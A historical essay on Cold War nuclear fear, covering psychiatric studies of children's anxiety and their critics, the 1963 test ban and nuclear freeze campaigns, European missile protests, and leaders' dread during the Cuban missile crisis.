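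American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980. According to *Global Environmental Change*, an article urging clinicians to take up climate change in the same way, the organization grew to 135,000 clinicians. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. *People’s Responses to Nuclear Weapons* notes that in 1982 members of the American Psychological Association widely supported a resolution for an immediate halt to the arms race.

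In 2023, 137 medical journals published an editorial that listed the end of the Cold War among the things health professionals had helped bring about (described in Matsubara, 2023, *Raising Our Voices against Nuclear War*). An editorial by and for health professionals is weak evidence for that claim.

A physician who knows how many burn beds a city has can say with some authority that there would be too few after a nuclear attack. Psychiatrists had no comparable knowledge of how the threat of war alone affected people. They had to find out by asking, and most of the dispute was about how they asked and how they interpreted the answers.

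### Silence as a symptom

Mack and Beardslee were struck by how little anyone knew about young people's feelings about the nuclear threat. In a passage quoted by The Harvard Crimson, they suspected that adults had entered "a kind of compact with ourselves not to know," because the effect on children was too horrifying to look at. Beardslee later gave another reason for avoiding the subject. American and Soviet citizens were potential victims of the weapons but also potential perpetrators, because they were paying for them.

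In 1985, the British psychoanalyst Hanna Segal told colleagues in Hamburg that psychiatrists who stayed silent about the nuclear threat were in denial too. *Splitting Atomic Minds* (Proctor, 2024) sets out the argument of her paper, "Silence is the Real Crime." Segal thought that most people knew a nuclear war was possible and would kill nearly everyone, yet refused to picture it and did nothing to change policy. Analysts keep their opinions to themselves so as not to influence their patients. Segal accepted this rule in the consulting room, but thought that outside it neutrality could become a "shield of denial." She had worried that speaking in public would interfere with her patients' treatment, but decided that the issue was too important to leave alone. She also had in mind the Argentinian Psychoanalytic Association, which had stayed officially neutral under a military dictatorship,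 and she sided with the analysts who left it.

Segal's clinical work fits awkwardly with this. One patient, whom she called Mrs A., was preoccupied with nuclear war and reproached herself for missing a meeting of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. When Segal brought up a coming break in their sessions, Mrs A. said she hated last sessions and wished she could "just push a button and make it disappear." Segal told her that she wished to annihilate herself and the world, and reported that this brought lasting relief. Proctor points out that Segal's interpretation left out the real danger of war, and that nothing suggests Mrs A. ever got to a meeting.

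Segal traced a patient's fear to the patient's own mind, while telling colleagues that the calm public was in denial. A theory that treats both fear and calm as symptoms cannot be used to judge how frightened to be. Analysts could also apply it to activists. The historian Ronald Fraser, who was in analysis at about the same time, told his analyst that he had joined a march against the arms race, then lay in silence, expecting the analyst to attribute his marching to "some kind of infantile defiance."

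Someone who believes that a catastrophe is coming and that people can prevent it has a good reason to say so, and doctors have the advantage that people listen to them. That reason holds whether or not silence is a symptom. Calling it one only adds the claim that people who disagree, or have other things to do, are unwell.

### The 1983 hearing

The researchers reached their largest official audience on September 20, 1983, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on Children, Youth, and Families, published as *Children's fears of war* (1984). Mirga reported the testimony of three young witnesses, who spoke to a packed room. Jessica Fiedler, an 11-year-old from Iowa, said many children were afraid they had no future, and added, "I want a future, too." Ursell Austin, 16, from Oakland, said she thought about the bomb almost every day and wondered whether she should have children. She had learned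 about nuclear weapons by chance, from a television program on Hiroshima, and none of her schools had mentioned them.

Three witnesses can show that some children were frightened, but not how many. Mack told the committee that the share of high school seniors who often worried about nuclear war had risen fourfold since 1975, and that the share expecting annihilation had risen 61 percent. His figures came from the Michigan surveys, the best source available, but he chose to give relative increases, the form in which the results sound most alarming. In 1982, nearly two thirds of seniors still did not agree that annihilation was likely.

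His other evidence was weaker. About half of the high school students in the task force's own study had said that "nuclear advances" affected their thoughts about marriage and their plans, but the study covered nuclear power plants as well as weapons. When the researchers asked one group what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, one answer included pipes, smokestacks and red warning lights. The last group filled in the questionnaire in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Some of the students may have been thinking about reactors.

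The committee's Republicans said that defense policy was not the committee's business, regardless of who testified. Thomas Bliley of Virginia added that if the Democrats were serious, they would look into the curriculum guides and comic books whose pictures were "guaranteed to keep your children awake at night." Both parties were offering to protect children from fear, but they disagreed about who was causing it.

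A short history of children's fears in The Appendix (2014) helps explain why this was such a powerful subject of debate. Victorian advice-givers saw fear as an obstacle children should learn to overcome, but their twentieth-century successors told parents to prevent it. By 1983, a child's fear implied that an adult had failed, and parents who were frightened themselves felt even guiltier.

### Coles and the children with other worries

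The best-known critic was Robert Coles, a psychiatrist at Mack's university, Harvard, who was famous for his long interviews with children. Speaking to scientists at Los Alamos in the summer of 1984, he complained that reporters and social scientists did quick interviews with children who had just seen a television drama about nuclear war: "They are told, 'We're frightened,' and they believe it." He wanted to know which children were frightened, where they lived, and who "doesn't give a damn about the nuclear bomb."

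Coles told The Harvard Crimson that he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked to him about drugs, drink and a future with no work. Pueblo children in New Mexico were more concerned with their doubts about the "Anglo World" than with its weapons. Coles concluded that deep worry about nuclear war was largely, if not entirely, confined to upper-class children whose parents were involved in the antinuclear movement. He also wondered whether some of these children were only pretending to be worried.

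Beardslee replied that Coles's published account did not explain how he had found the children, how many he had interviewed, how he had picked the ones he described or what he had told them about the purpose of the interviews. The figures Coles gave the Crimson cover only the number of children. Thirty conversations with a child should reveal what matters to that child, but they cannot show that other children are similar, especially if Coles chose the most striking cases.

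Beardslee also cited the Michigan surveys, in which black students and students not bound for college were more likely than others to expect annihilation. This is a strong answer to the claim that poorer teenagers were unconcerned, but it doesn't quite answer Coles's point about proportion, since Escalona's poorer children had brought up war much less often than the richer ones when nobody prompted them. The Chicago interviews also used an open question and found no class difference, but they included only lower-middle-class to upper-middle-class students, and so few of the children Coles was talking about.

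The part of Coles's claim about activist parents has less support. The Toronto students who felt afraid almost every day were poorer than the rest, and their parents were no more or less likely to have been activists. In Finland, children of every social class feared war. Coles was wrong that nuclear fear was confined to the children of affluent activists, but he was probably right that many poor children had more urgent worries, which is a useful correction to studies that covered only the bomb.

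Mack conceded more to Coles than the publicity suggested. He and Beardslee had already written that they could not tell from their questionnaire how nuclear war compared with young people's other concerns. In an interview with the Crimson, Mack asked for better surveys, longer interviews and studies of families, which was most of what Coles wanted.

### "Terrorizing Children"

In 1985 the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn published a harsher attack, "Terrorizing Children," in the magazine *Commentary*. Soon afterwards, Finn took a senior post in Reagan's Department of Education. "The Scandal of Peace Education," a later *Commentary* article, repeats their verdict that amateurs in survey work had done most of the studies and that even the others combined shoddy methods with a political purpose.

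Some of the surveys were certainly amateur. In 1982 Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group that promoted lessons on nuclear war, handed out thousands of questionnaires to high school students at a "Day of Dialogue." A senior at a high school near Boston surveyed 950 schoolmates, and a physician in Akron, Ohio, collected more than 700 responses. Anyone relying only on studies like these had good reason to distrust the results. But Bachman asked about nuclear war as part of a large study of what young people thought about many subjects, and Solantaus asked about it in Finland as part of a health survey. Neither study was amateur, and both found a great deal of worry. A researcher's political motive is a reason to check the method, but it does not make a properly drawn sample wrong, and some of the studies hold up when checked.

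The charge of overstatement is fair, though, and Mack is the clearest example. In 1983 the National Education Association published *Choices*, a teaching unit written by the Union of Concerned Scientists. At the beginning of the unit, Mack told teachers that recent studies "demonstrate" that the arms race had "a significantly adverse impact on the emotional lives of young people." The following year he urged caution about "claiming importance for the findings thus far." In 1986 Beardslee wrote that no study had demonstrated that the threat caused serious psychological illness. Distress short of illness would count as an adverse impact, but the studies had barely separated the effect of the arms race from other causes of teenagers' distress.

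Adelson and Finn's title made a different accusation, that adults were creating the fear. The teaching guide *Choices* gives an idea of what they meant. In one lesson, the teacher showed 13-year-olds a picture of a mushroom cloud, read them a child's description of Hiroshima and had them list their feelings in small groups. In a later exercise, the class could draw circles on a map of its own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide advised teachers to admit they were afraid, to make it easier for students to do so too. *Commentary* warned that lessons meant to relieve children's fear might be causing it. *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, by the leading conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes the magazine as calling such teaching "gratuitous sadism."

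In 1984, Crisis Magazine blamed the freeze movement for the rise in worry about nuclear war, relying mainly on the same Michigan figures that Mack had taken to Congress. It argued that worry had multiplied since the mid-1970s while American policy had hardly changed between Carter and Reagan, so the campaign must have caused the increase.

The freeze campaigners did not start the rise in students' worry about nuclear war. Worry had been rising steadily since 1976, several years before the freeze movement began. Bachman's team also questioned students every spring, so the widely quoted 1982 figures predate the campaigners' work in schools, which Commentary itself says began that fall. Campaigners' speeches and press coverage could have added to the last part of the rise, but nobody can now say by how much.

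Critics had a stronger case when they claimed only that some lessons frightened children without helping them, because people inside the movement were saying the same. Sanford Gottlieb, who ran a campus group against nuclear war, wrote in 1985 that many students in nuclear war courses were "feeling more impotent and depressed than before the class began." The psychologist Barbara Tizard, in *Problematic Aspects of Nuclear Education*, questioned the assumption that teachers should arouse an appropriate level of concern and supply facts about the weapons. She thought too little attention had been given to other influences on whether students could think critically about nuclear war. Beardslee knew of one preliminary evaluation of a program, which was positive, and asked for much fuller studies. The dispute over the curricula went on for years with almost no evidence of their effects on students.

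### Tetlock on foreign policy advice

Philip Tetlock was harder to dismiss as a partisan because he was himself a psychologist who studied how policymakers think. In "Psychological Advice on Foreign Policy" (1986), he argued that his colleagues were advising on relations with the Soviet Union more confidently than their research justified.

Much of that advice relied on a real phenomenon in which two countries each arm for defense, mistake the other's preparations for aggression, and arm further. Reassurance would have helped to end the Cold War if it was a spiral of this kind, but would have been dangerous if the Soviet Union was looking for weakness to exploit. Experiments on misperception show that such spirals can happen, but they can't establish what the Soviet leadership wanted.

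*Choices* shows how easily a psychological insight could become a political conclusion. It asked students how a quarrel over a borrowed bicycle might turn out if they assumed that the other person was a friend, a stranger or an enemy. The assumption does matter there, but *Commentary* objected that the unit then treated American distrust of the Soviet Union as a similar mistaken assumption, and that its fact sheet mentioned the Soviet Union's unfriendly neighbors but not its invasions of them.

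Psychologists could fairly answer that deterrence was a psychological theory about what would frighten foreign leaders into restraint, and that strategists with no training in psychology regularly advised on it. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* proposes a more modest role, in which psychologists document how people understand and react to the weapons, and policymakers can use the results. The 1982 resolution went well beyond that role. Its supporters were entitled to want an immediate halt to the arms race, but their psychology degrees did not make them more likely to be right about it.

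### Denial as an accusation

Coles objected when his colleagues described people who were not afraid as numb or in denial. He wrote that this amounted to saying they had fallen back on primitive defenses "presumably unworthy of intelligent, thoughtful individuals." The Harvard Crimson more bluntly called it "bully tactics." It complained that the psychiatrists were accusing their opponents of a psychological deficiency, rather than of bad motives as people do in ordinary political arguments.

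They argued in their defense that denial is real and that clinicians constantly see it in patients who will not discuss a tumor or a failing marriage. That is true, and some people surely did deny the nuclear danger. Segal was more careful than most. She described her account of whole nations as an analogy rather than a diagnosis, and accepted that sane people can make up a group that behaves madly. But a psychoanalyst's authority does not extend to an analogy about nations.

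By the early 1980s most Americans accepted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so someone who shared that view but supported deterrence because they thought the weapons were preventing war was not in denial. A therapist might have suspected denial in a patient who changed the subject whenever war came up, but could not infer it from the patient's opinion of the nuclear freeze. The critics were right about this, and no survey was needed to settle it because the mistake was one of reasoning.

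### Bombing runs and despair workshops

Campaigners had a practical reason to care whether the public was numb. Caldicott's standard speech described, street by street, what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded where she was speaking. Insiders called these speeches "bombing runs." Thousands of activists traced their commitment to one, and hundreds gave their own versions every week. But in 1984 Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said the time for them was past. She had realized this when an audience member interrupted to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

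Joanna Macy, a scholar of Buddhism, thought people already had more fear and despair than they could admit, so there was no point in adding any. She and a network called Interhelp developed workshops in which participants spoke about these feelings in a supportive group, on the theory that acknowledging them would free people to act. In Macy's 1983 book on the method, Frances Peavey advised organizers who showed frightening films not to follow them with more horrifying facts, calling that "a violent act."

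The communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti addressed the problem in their 1986 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They preferred the workshops to the speeches but noted that most participants were already at least slightly active, and that nobody could put the whole country through a half-day workshop. They proposed four approaches that could work on a larger scale, three emotional appeals and one behavior.

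Anger directs attention at whoever is responsible. A study of peace activists in the early 1960s found that anger and fear were their most characteristic emotions. Love gives people someone to protect, and in a 1965 experiment messages about fallout shelters were more persuasive when they described a threat to the listener's family rather than to the listener. For hope, people needed goals they could reach and a picture of a world without nuclear weapons, which the movement had barely begun to supply. The first step was an easy, public act, such as signing a petition. Petitioners had noticed that people were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before, presumably because they now wanted reasons for what they had done.

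This advice is shrewd, but its weakest part was the case against fear. Sandman and Valenti assumed that most of the public was numb, which surveys had not shown. They predicted that frightening speeches would make numb people more numb, and they called this prediction "our wager."

In 1953 Irving Janis helped run an experiment in which a frightening lecture on dental hygiene persuaded ninth graders less than a mild one. Textbooks repeated the result for decades, but two reviews in the early 1980s found that, in general, scarier messages persuaded people more. Sandman and Valenti, who reviewed this research, answered that the experiments in those reviews had used calm audiences and had not frightened them much. In one review the correlation between how frightening a message was and how frightened the audience became was only 0.36, so the message accounted for about 13 percent of the variation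 in fear. With anxious audiences, milder messages had worked as well as strong ones and sometimes better.

A much larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical recipient was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. The reviewers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

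The evidence therefore supports Sandman and Valenti's views on hope and action but counts against their view on fear, at least for the kinds of audience that researchers have studied. The effect was also larger in audiences with more women. This is partly consistent with the Connecticut dissertation, in which a frightening message about nuclear war made women more active and men less active, although the larger review did not find the kind of backfire seen in the men.

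Most of the experiments concerned health and safety, where a frightened person can get vaccinated or buy a smoke alarm. Nuclear war had no equivalent, so a speaker who had frightened an audience could not easily give them the thing that makes fear useful, an action to take, which is what the person who interrupted the speech was asking for. Sandman and Valenti thought the freeze campaign drew in millions of people in 1982 because it offered them something credible to hope for, and that by 1985 many of them no longer believed in it.

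## Public fear and arms control: the 1963 test ban and the nuclear freeze

Antinuclear speakers of the 1980s struggled to tell frightened audiences what to do. A generation earlier, campaigners against nuclear tests had found this easier, because the tests were already putting radioactive material into food and governments could stop them at any time. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The freeze campaign of the 1980s held bigger rallies and won statewide votes, but the superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

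### Fallout in milk and teeth

Strontium-90 was especially frightening to parents. It is chemically similar to calcium, so cows that eat contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones and teeth. Children were already drinking contaminated milk, whereas a nuclear war might never happen.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, reports that the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. A 2001 government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Many people found it easier to organize against fallout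 than against the much greater danger of nuclear war, which President Kennedy said could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour.

In St. Louis, a citizens' committee asked families to donate their children's baby teeth for testing. According to History News Network, it collected 320,000 teeth over 12 years through schools, churches, scout groups and dentists. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports the best-known result, that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

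This figure cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. Eric Reiss, a physician who presented the survey's results to the Senate in 1963, must have used earlier figures. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* page, Kennedy cited the findings when he signed the treaty, but he did not mention teeth in his televised address about it. He was already seeking a test ban when his science adviser received information on the survey. The survey more plausibly affected families, since thousands of them had a small part in measuring the danger.

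### SANE and Women Strike for Peace

SANE introduced itself in November 1957 with an advertisement in The New York Times: "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed." A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, Boyer reports, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing that had begun in 1958.

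Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day strike on November 1, 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but notes that the group's historian could not verify it. The organizers arranged the strike in less than six weeks, using telephone trees and chain letters. Several had belonged to SANE and thought its male leaders were too slow and not alarmed enough.

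The women called for boycotts of fresh milk and explained how to use powdered milk instead. They carried placards reading "Pure Milk, Not Poison" and "Let the Children Grow." The Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother* says they chose this simple language deliberately and were less politically naive than they looked, since some had been union or peace activists in the 1930s or 1940s. The approach served them well in December 1962, when the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of their leaders to look for communist influence. Supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses. Blanche Posner told the committee that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 along with the Wheaties and milk.

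The strike's slogan, "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race," shows that its organizers wanted far more than clean milk. But their most urgent goal was to end atmospheric testing, and Robinson thinks most Americans clearly understood that goal.

### What the treaty did and why concern fell

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, acknowledged that it would not reduce stockpiles, stop the production of weapons or restrict their use in war. He listed four benefits, in this order: reducing tension, reducing fallout, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. He used some of his most emotional language when he talked about fallout. The number of children with leukemia or bone cancer might seem statistically small,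 he said, but "it is not a statistical issue." He added that children had no lobby in Washington, although Women Strike for Peace had lobbied on their behalf.

Campaigners had wanted to end all testing, but underground tests continued after the 1963 treaty, some of them 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Bernard Feld, a physicist and arms control specialist, later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster." China and France never signed it and together carried out more than 70 further atmospheric tests.

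Public concern still fell, partly for the reasons Boyer gives and partly because the treaty had dealt with the harm that people had organized against. Fallout had made people care about nuclear weapons, but mainly about the contamination of their food. A mother who had picketed over fallout in milk had little reason to picket an underground test in Nevada. Many campaigners stayed active but changed subjects. Women Strike for Peace turned to Vietnam, and the St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, took up other kinds of pollution.

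### Did public fear produce the test ban?

The historian Lawrence Wittner has made the fullest case that public protest led to nuclear restraint. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), he argues that governments wanted to build, test and sometimes use nuclear weapons, and that protest forced them to hold back. In *The Power of Protest* (2004), he likens a history of nuclear restraint that omits the disarmament movement to a history of civil rights laws that omits the civil rights movement.

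His best evidence is what officials said in private. In 1957, after weapons scientists urged President Eisenhower to continue testing, he replied that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms." The Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests in March 1958. Eisenhower complained that people had come to believe testing was evil, when it was "not evil." That fall the United States and Britain stopped testing too.

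The declassified documents support Wittner on this episode. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States." He feared losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. In Japan, where fallout had sickened the crew of a fishing boat in 1954, 32 million people had signed a petition against the bomb. Fear abroad therefore mattered in Washington, as well as fear at home.

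But public opinion does not explain why the treaty came in 1963. In January 1959 John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones, though he had argued against any halt to testing. Dulles thought the proposal would be a public relations disaster, yet Eisenhower made a similar offer that April. The Western governments offered atmospheric bans again in 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union refused each time. In 1963 it agreed, and the resulting treaty looked much like McCone's proposal.

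Fear of fallout did not stop either side from resuming tests in 1961, with the Soviet Union going first, during the Berlin crisis. "They had spit in our eye three times," Kennedy said after its third test, explaining why he had ordered underground tests to begin. He waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests, and Wittner attributes this delay to public opinion. Kennedy also worried that people could photograph the mushroom cloud from a test in Nevada, and wanted that test at the end of the series. Before the 1962 tests, Kaysen told him in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that if the Soviets rejected an atmospheric ban, the United States would be "in a better public position" when it started testing, but that this alone was not a sufficient reason to propose a ban. Public opinion clearly affected how Kennedy presented and timed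 the tests, but he still held them.

The main rival explanation is that the treaty was a bargain between governments that had their own reasons to want it. They had argued for years over inspections to tell small earthquakes from secret underground tests. The Americans wanted about 20 inspections a year, later reduced this to between eight and ten, and privately would have accepted five. The Soviets would not go above three, and Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors because instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect them. This made it the easiest ban to negotiate, and it was also the one frightened parents most wanted.

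Both governments also had China in mind. Kennedy hoped a treaty would pressure it not to build a bomb. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who said after Kennedy's death that the president had been willing to "consider politically dangerous moves" to make China comply. Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty in Moscow, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one nation refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject." Isolating China this way would work only if people around the world cared about fallout, so the bargaining also relied on public feeling.

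Wittner's best reply on 1963 is the role of Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy called for better relations and announced new talks. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave the major credit for the treaty to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote that world opinion was primarily responsible. Both advisers were in a position to know, but they were looking back on a popular success. Cousins's influence also came from his access to the two leaders rather than from public protest.

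Public pressure probably led the United States to begin negotiating in 1958 and made it politically difficult to stop. To judge how much it contributed in 1963, historians would need Soviet records of why Khrushchev accepted a limited ban that he had flatly rejected until late that spring. Wittner's case would be stronger if those records showed that Khrushchev's colleagues had discussed protest and world opinion, and weaker if they had talked mostly about China and inspectors.

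### The nuclear freeze

The defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed the freeze in 1980. It appealed to people because they did not need to understand missile accuracy or throw-weight to support it. Both sides would simply stop the arms race. In March 1982, well over a hundred Vermont town meetings endorsed the idea. On June 12, nearly a million people rallied against the arms race in New York City, the largest demonstration in American history up to then. That fall, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

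The freeze fared less well in Washington. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze resolution in June 1982 by 26 votes to 9. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reports Reagan's objection that a freeze would lock the Soviets into a superior military position. The full House passed a resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149, after 42 hours of debate over six days. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, compared the whole business to "grasping at jello."

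By then the resolution had little force. It was nonbinding, and it left negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that Reagan's supporters had also added a condition that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. Reagan still rejected the resolution, saying in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983) that an immediate freeze would prevent the balance of forces the resolution itself called for. On October 31 the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983). The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost 49 states to Reagan.

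The freeze campaign may have had more effect on the budget. The administration wanted 200 MX missiles, and Congress eventually paid for 50. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that winning the money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name." But the MX was also expensive and hard to base safely, so the campaign cannot explain the whole reduction.

### The European missiles and the argument over Angst

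European protesters had a more specific target: the American cruise and Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to station in Western Europe from late 1983 in answer to the Soviet SS-20. The movement wanted both sides' missiles removed and, in the words of a Wilson Center essay, a nuclear-free zone "from Poland to Portugal." At Greenham Common in England, women used bolt cutters to cut through the fence around a cruise missile base and decorated what was left with ribbon and webs of twine. An estimated five million people joined antinuclear demonstrations in the fall of 1983.

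In West Germany, people also argued about whether fear (*Angst*) belonged in politics. The country would host the Pershings and was a likely battlefield if a superpower war stayed limited to Europe. The philosopher Günther Anders had been writing since the 1950s that people needed the courage to be afraid, because the danger was greater than they could imagine. Many protesters agreed and said openly that they were frightened. When a Protestant church congress met in Hamburg in June 1981 under the motto "Fear not," peace demonstrators marched through the city telling people to be afraid. Supporters of the missiles, including Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, answered that fear was a poor adviser. They thought a frightened country would give in to threats, and that Moscow would notice.

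Anders was right that calm people are not necessarily more rational than frightened ones. But West Germans could not judge from their fear of nuclear war whether the Pershings made one more likely. Supporters of the missiles were afraid too, mainly of Soviet blackmail. Wittner concedes that playing on fear can backfire, because hawks can use it to argue for more weapons. Boyer notes that earlier American opposition to nuclear testing weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose and grew when it eased. If fear of war always helped the peace movement, one would expect the opposite.

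In March 1983 West German voters elected a government that supported the missiles. The parliament approved them on November 22, and the first ones arrived soon afterward.

### Protest, strength and the treaty of 1987

Four years later the superpowers agreed to scrap these missiles and the SS-20s. Reagan had proposed this in November 1981 as the "zero option." According to Wittner, he did so under pressure from European leaders who were facing protests at home, and key officials went along because they expected the Soviets to refuse. The Soviets did refuse at first. When Gorbachev later accepted, some of NATO's hawks were horrified, but Secretary of State Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite." Kenneth Adelman, the head of Reagan's arms control agency, said, "We had to take yes for an answer."

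People who credit military strength for the 1987 deal can point to the order of events. Under the zero option of 1981, Moscow would have given up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for NATO cancelling a planned deployment. By 1987, Moscow could get rid of Pershings that were already in Germany. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, the Soviets would have had less reason to give up their SS-20s. This is a good argument, although it does not show that Gorbachev's predecessors would ever have made the same deal.

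Soviet weakness is a less complete explanation. The economy was stagnating and the arms race was expensive, so Gorbachev had reasons to want better relations. But the treaty covered only a small fraction of the two arsenals and saved little money, and a weak government might instead have kept its missiles.

Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions and demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organizations. In the conversation with Carroll and Lifton, Lifton recalled that Yevgeny Chazov, the cardiologist who led the Soviet side of the international physicians' movement, was close to Gorbachev and regularly gave him the movement's papers on the medical effects of nuclear war. Lifton, himself a member of the movement, said only that this could have been a major source of Gorbachev's views.

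Protest had weakened by 1987, so it cannot have forced anyone to sign that year. It seems to have mattered earlier, by helping produce an offer that Reagan's government could not easily withdraw. The deployment may then have given the Soviets a reason to accept it. Soviet leadership records could test this by showing how much Gorbachev and his colleagues wanted the Pershings gone, and whether they cited the activists in their private discussions of the treaty. On the American side, the question is whether anyone would have proposed the zero option in 1981 without the protests in Europe.

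### Why the freeze did not become policy

The test ban campaign had a concrete harm to point to, strontium-90 in food, along with a simple demand and supporters who believed they could make governments listen. The freeze campaign also had a simple demand and, for a while, supporters who shared that belief, but it had no comparable harm to point to because new missiles in silos did not contaminate anyone's food. This may help explain why so many people supported the freeze and so few did anything for it.

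But the missing harm cannot be the whole explanation. The European missiles did not poison milk either, and governments abolished them.

The freeze would also have required governments to give up much more than the test ban did. A halt is attractive to a country that thinks it is ahead. In 1958 a scientific panel told Eisenhower that the United States would lead the Soviet Union in nearly every class of weapon by the end of that year, and in 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that even a complete test ban would probably favor the United States. Reagan, however, believed a freeze would favor the Soviet Union. He may have been wrong about the military balance, but rallies were unlikely to change his mind about it.

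The 1963 treaty had also let the weapons establishment continue its work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, and the laboratories kept their staff and their test site in Nevada. A freeze would have required the laboratories to stop testing and the factories to stop making warheads.

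## Leaders' own dread of nuclear war and their decisions

Protesters could press governments to hold back, but only a handful of leaders could decide to use nuclear weapons, and several of them were frightened too. Their diaries, letters and conversations give a fair idea of what they felt. It is harder to tell whether fear changed their decisions, because they usually had other reasons for them.

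### Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962

Kennedy worried about accidental war before the Cuban missile crisis. He had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how the European powers went to war in 1914. In July 1962, he wrote to Khrushchev that misunderstanding and "mutual irritation" had often helped start wars (Pagliarini, 2021).

On October 27, the worst day of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off. That evening he had his brother Robert privately assure the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

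During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* describes the letter as long, rambling and fearful of a drift toward war. Some months later, Khrushchev told Norman Cousins of SANE that he had asked his military advisers whether standing firm might kill 500 million people, and that they had looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. According to Cousins (1977), in *The Cuban missile crisis*, Khrushchev said the advisers were more afraid that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse them of weakness, and he thought, "To hell with these maniacs."

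Khrushchev had reasons to tell the story this way. The Chinese were calling him a coward, and he was talking to an American peace campaigner. The letter is better evidence because he wrote it during the crisis, although a leader who wants a deal may also exaggerate his alarm.

The psychologist James Blight made the fullest case that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (Blight, 1990) starts from the idea that the leaders of earlier wars would have stopped if a crystal ball had shown them the results. Kennedy and Khrushchev had something close to one, because they knew what nuclear war would do and could see themselves losing control of events. Blight argues that the resulting fear made them cautious, so they stopped trying to win and looked for a way out. McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, endorsed the book and wrote that he remembered the fear well.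 Khrushchev's son Sergei said the same was true of the Soviet leadership.

The argument depends on what the leaders feared. A leader who mainly fears an enemy's attack may want to strike first, while one who fears losing control has a reason to slow down, because every military move is another chance for something to go wrong.

For about 25 years most Americans heard a different explanation, which the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* calls the "finest hour" interpretation. In this version, Kennedy was skillfully tough and Khrushchev backed down. Khrushchev could have been terrified in either version, so the disagreement is about Kennedy. His secret offer to remove the missiles from Turkey supports Blight, since a president who was sure his threats were working had less need to offer anything. But Kennedy told his advisers that most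 people would consider the trade fair, and the missiles were already obsolete, so he could have made the offer without being frightened.

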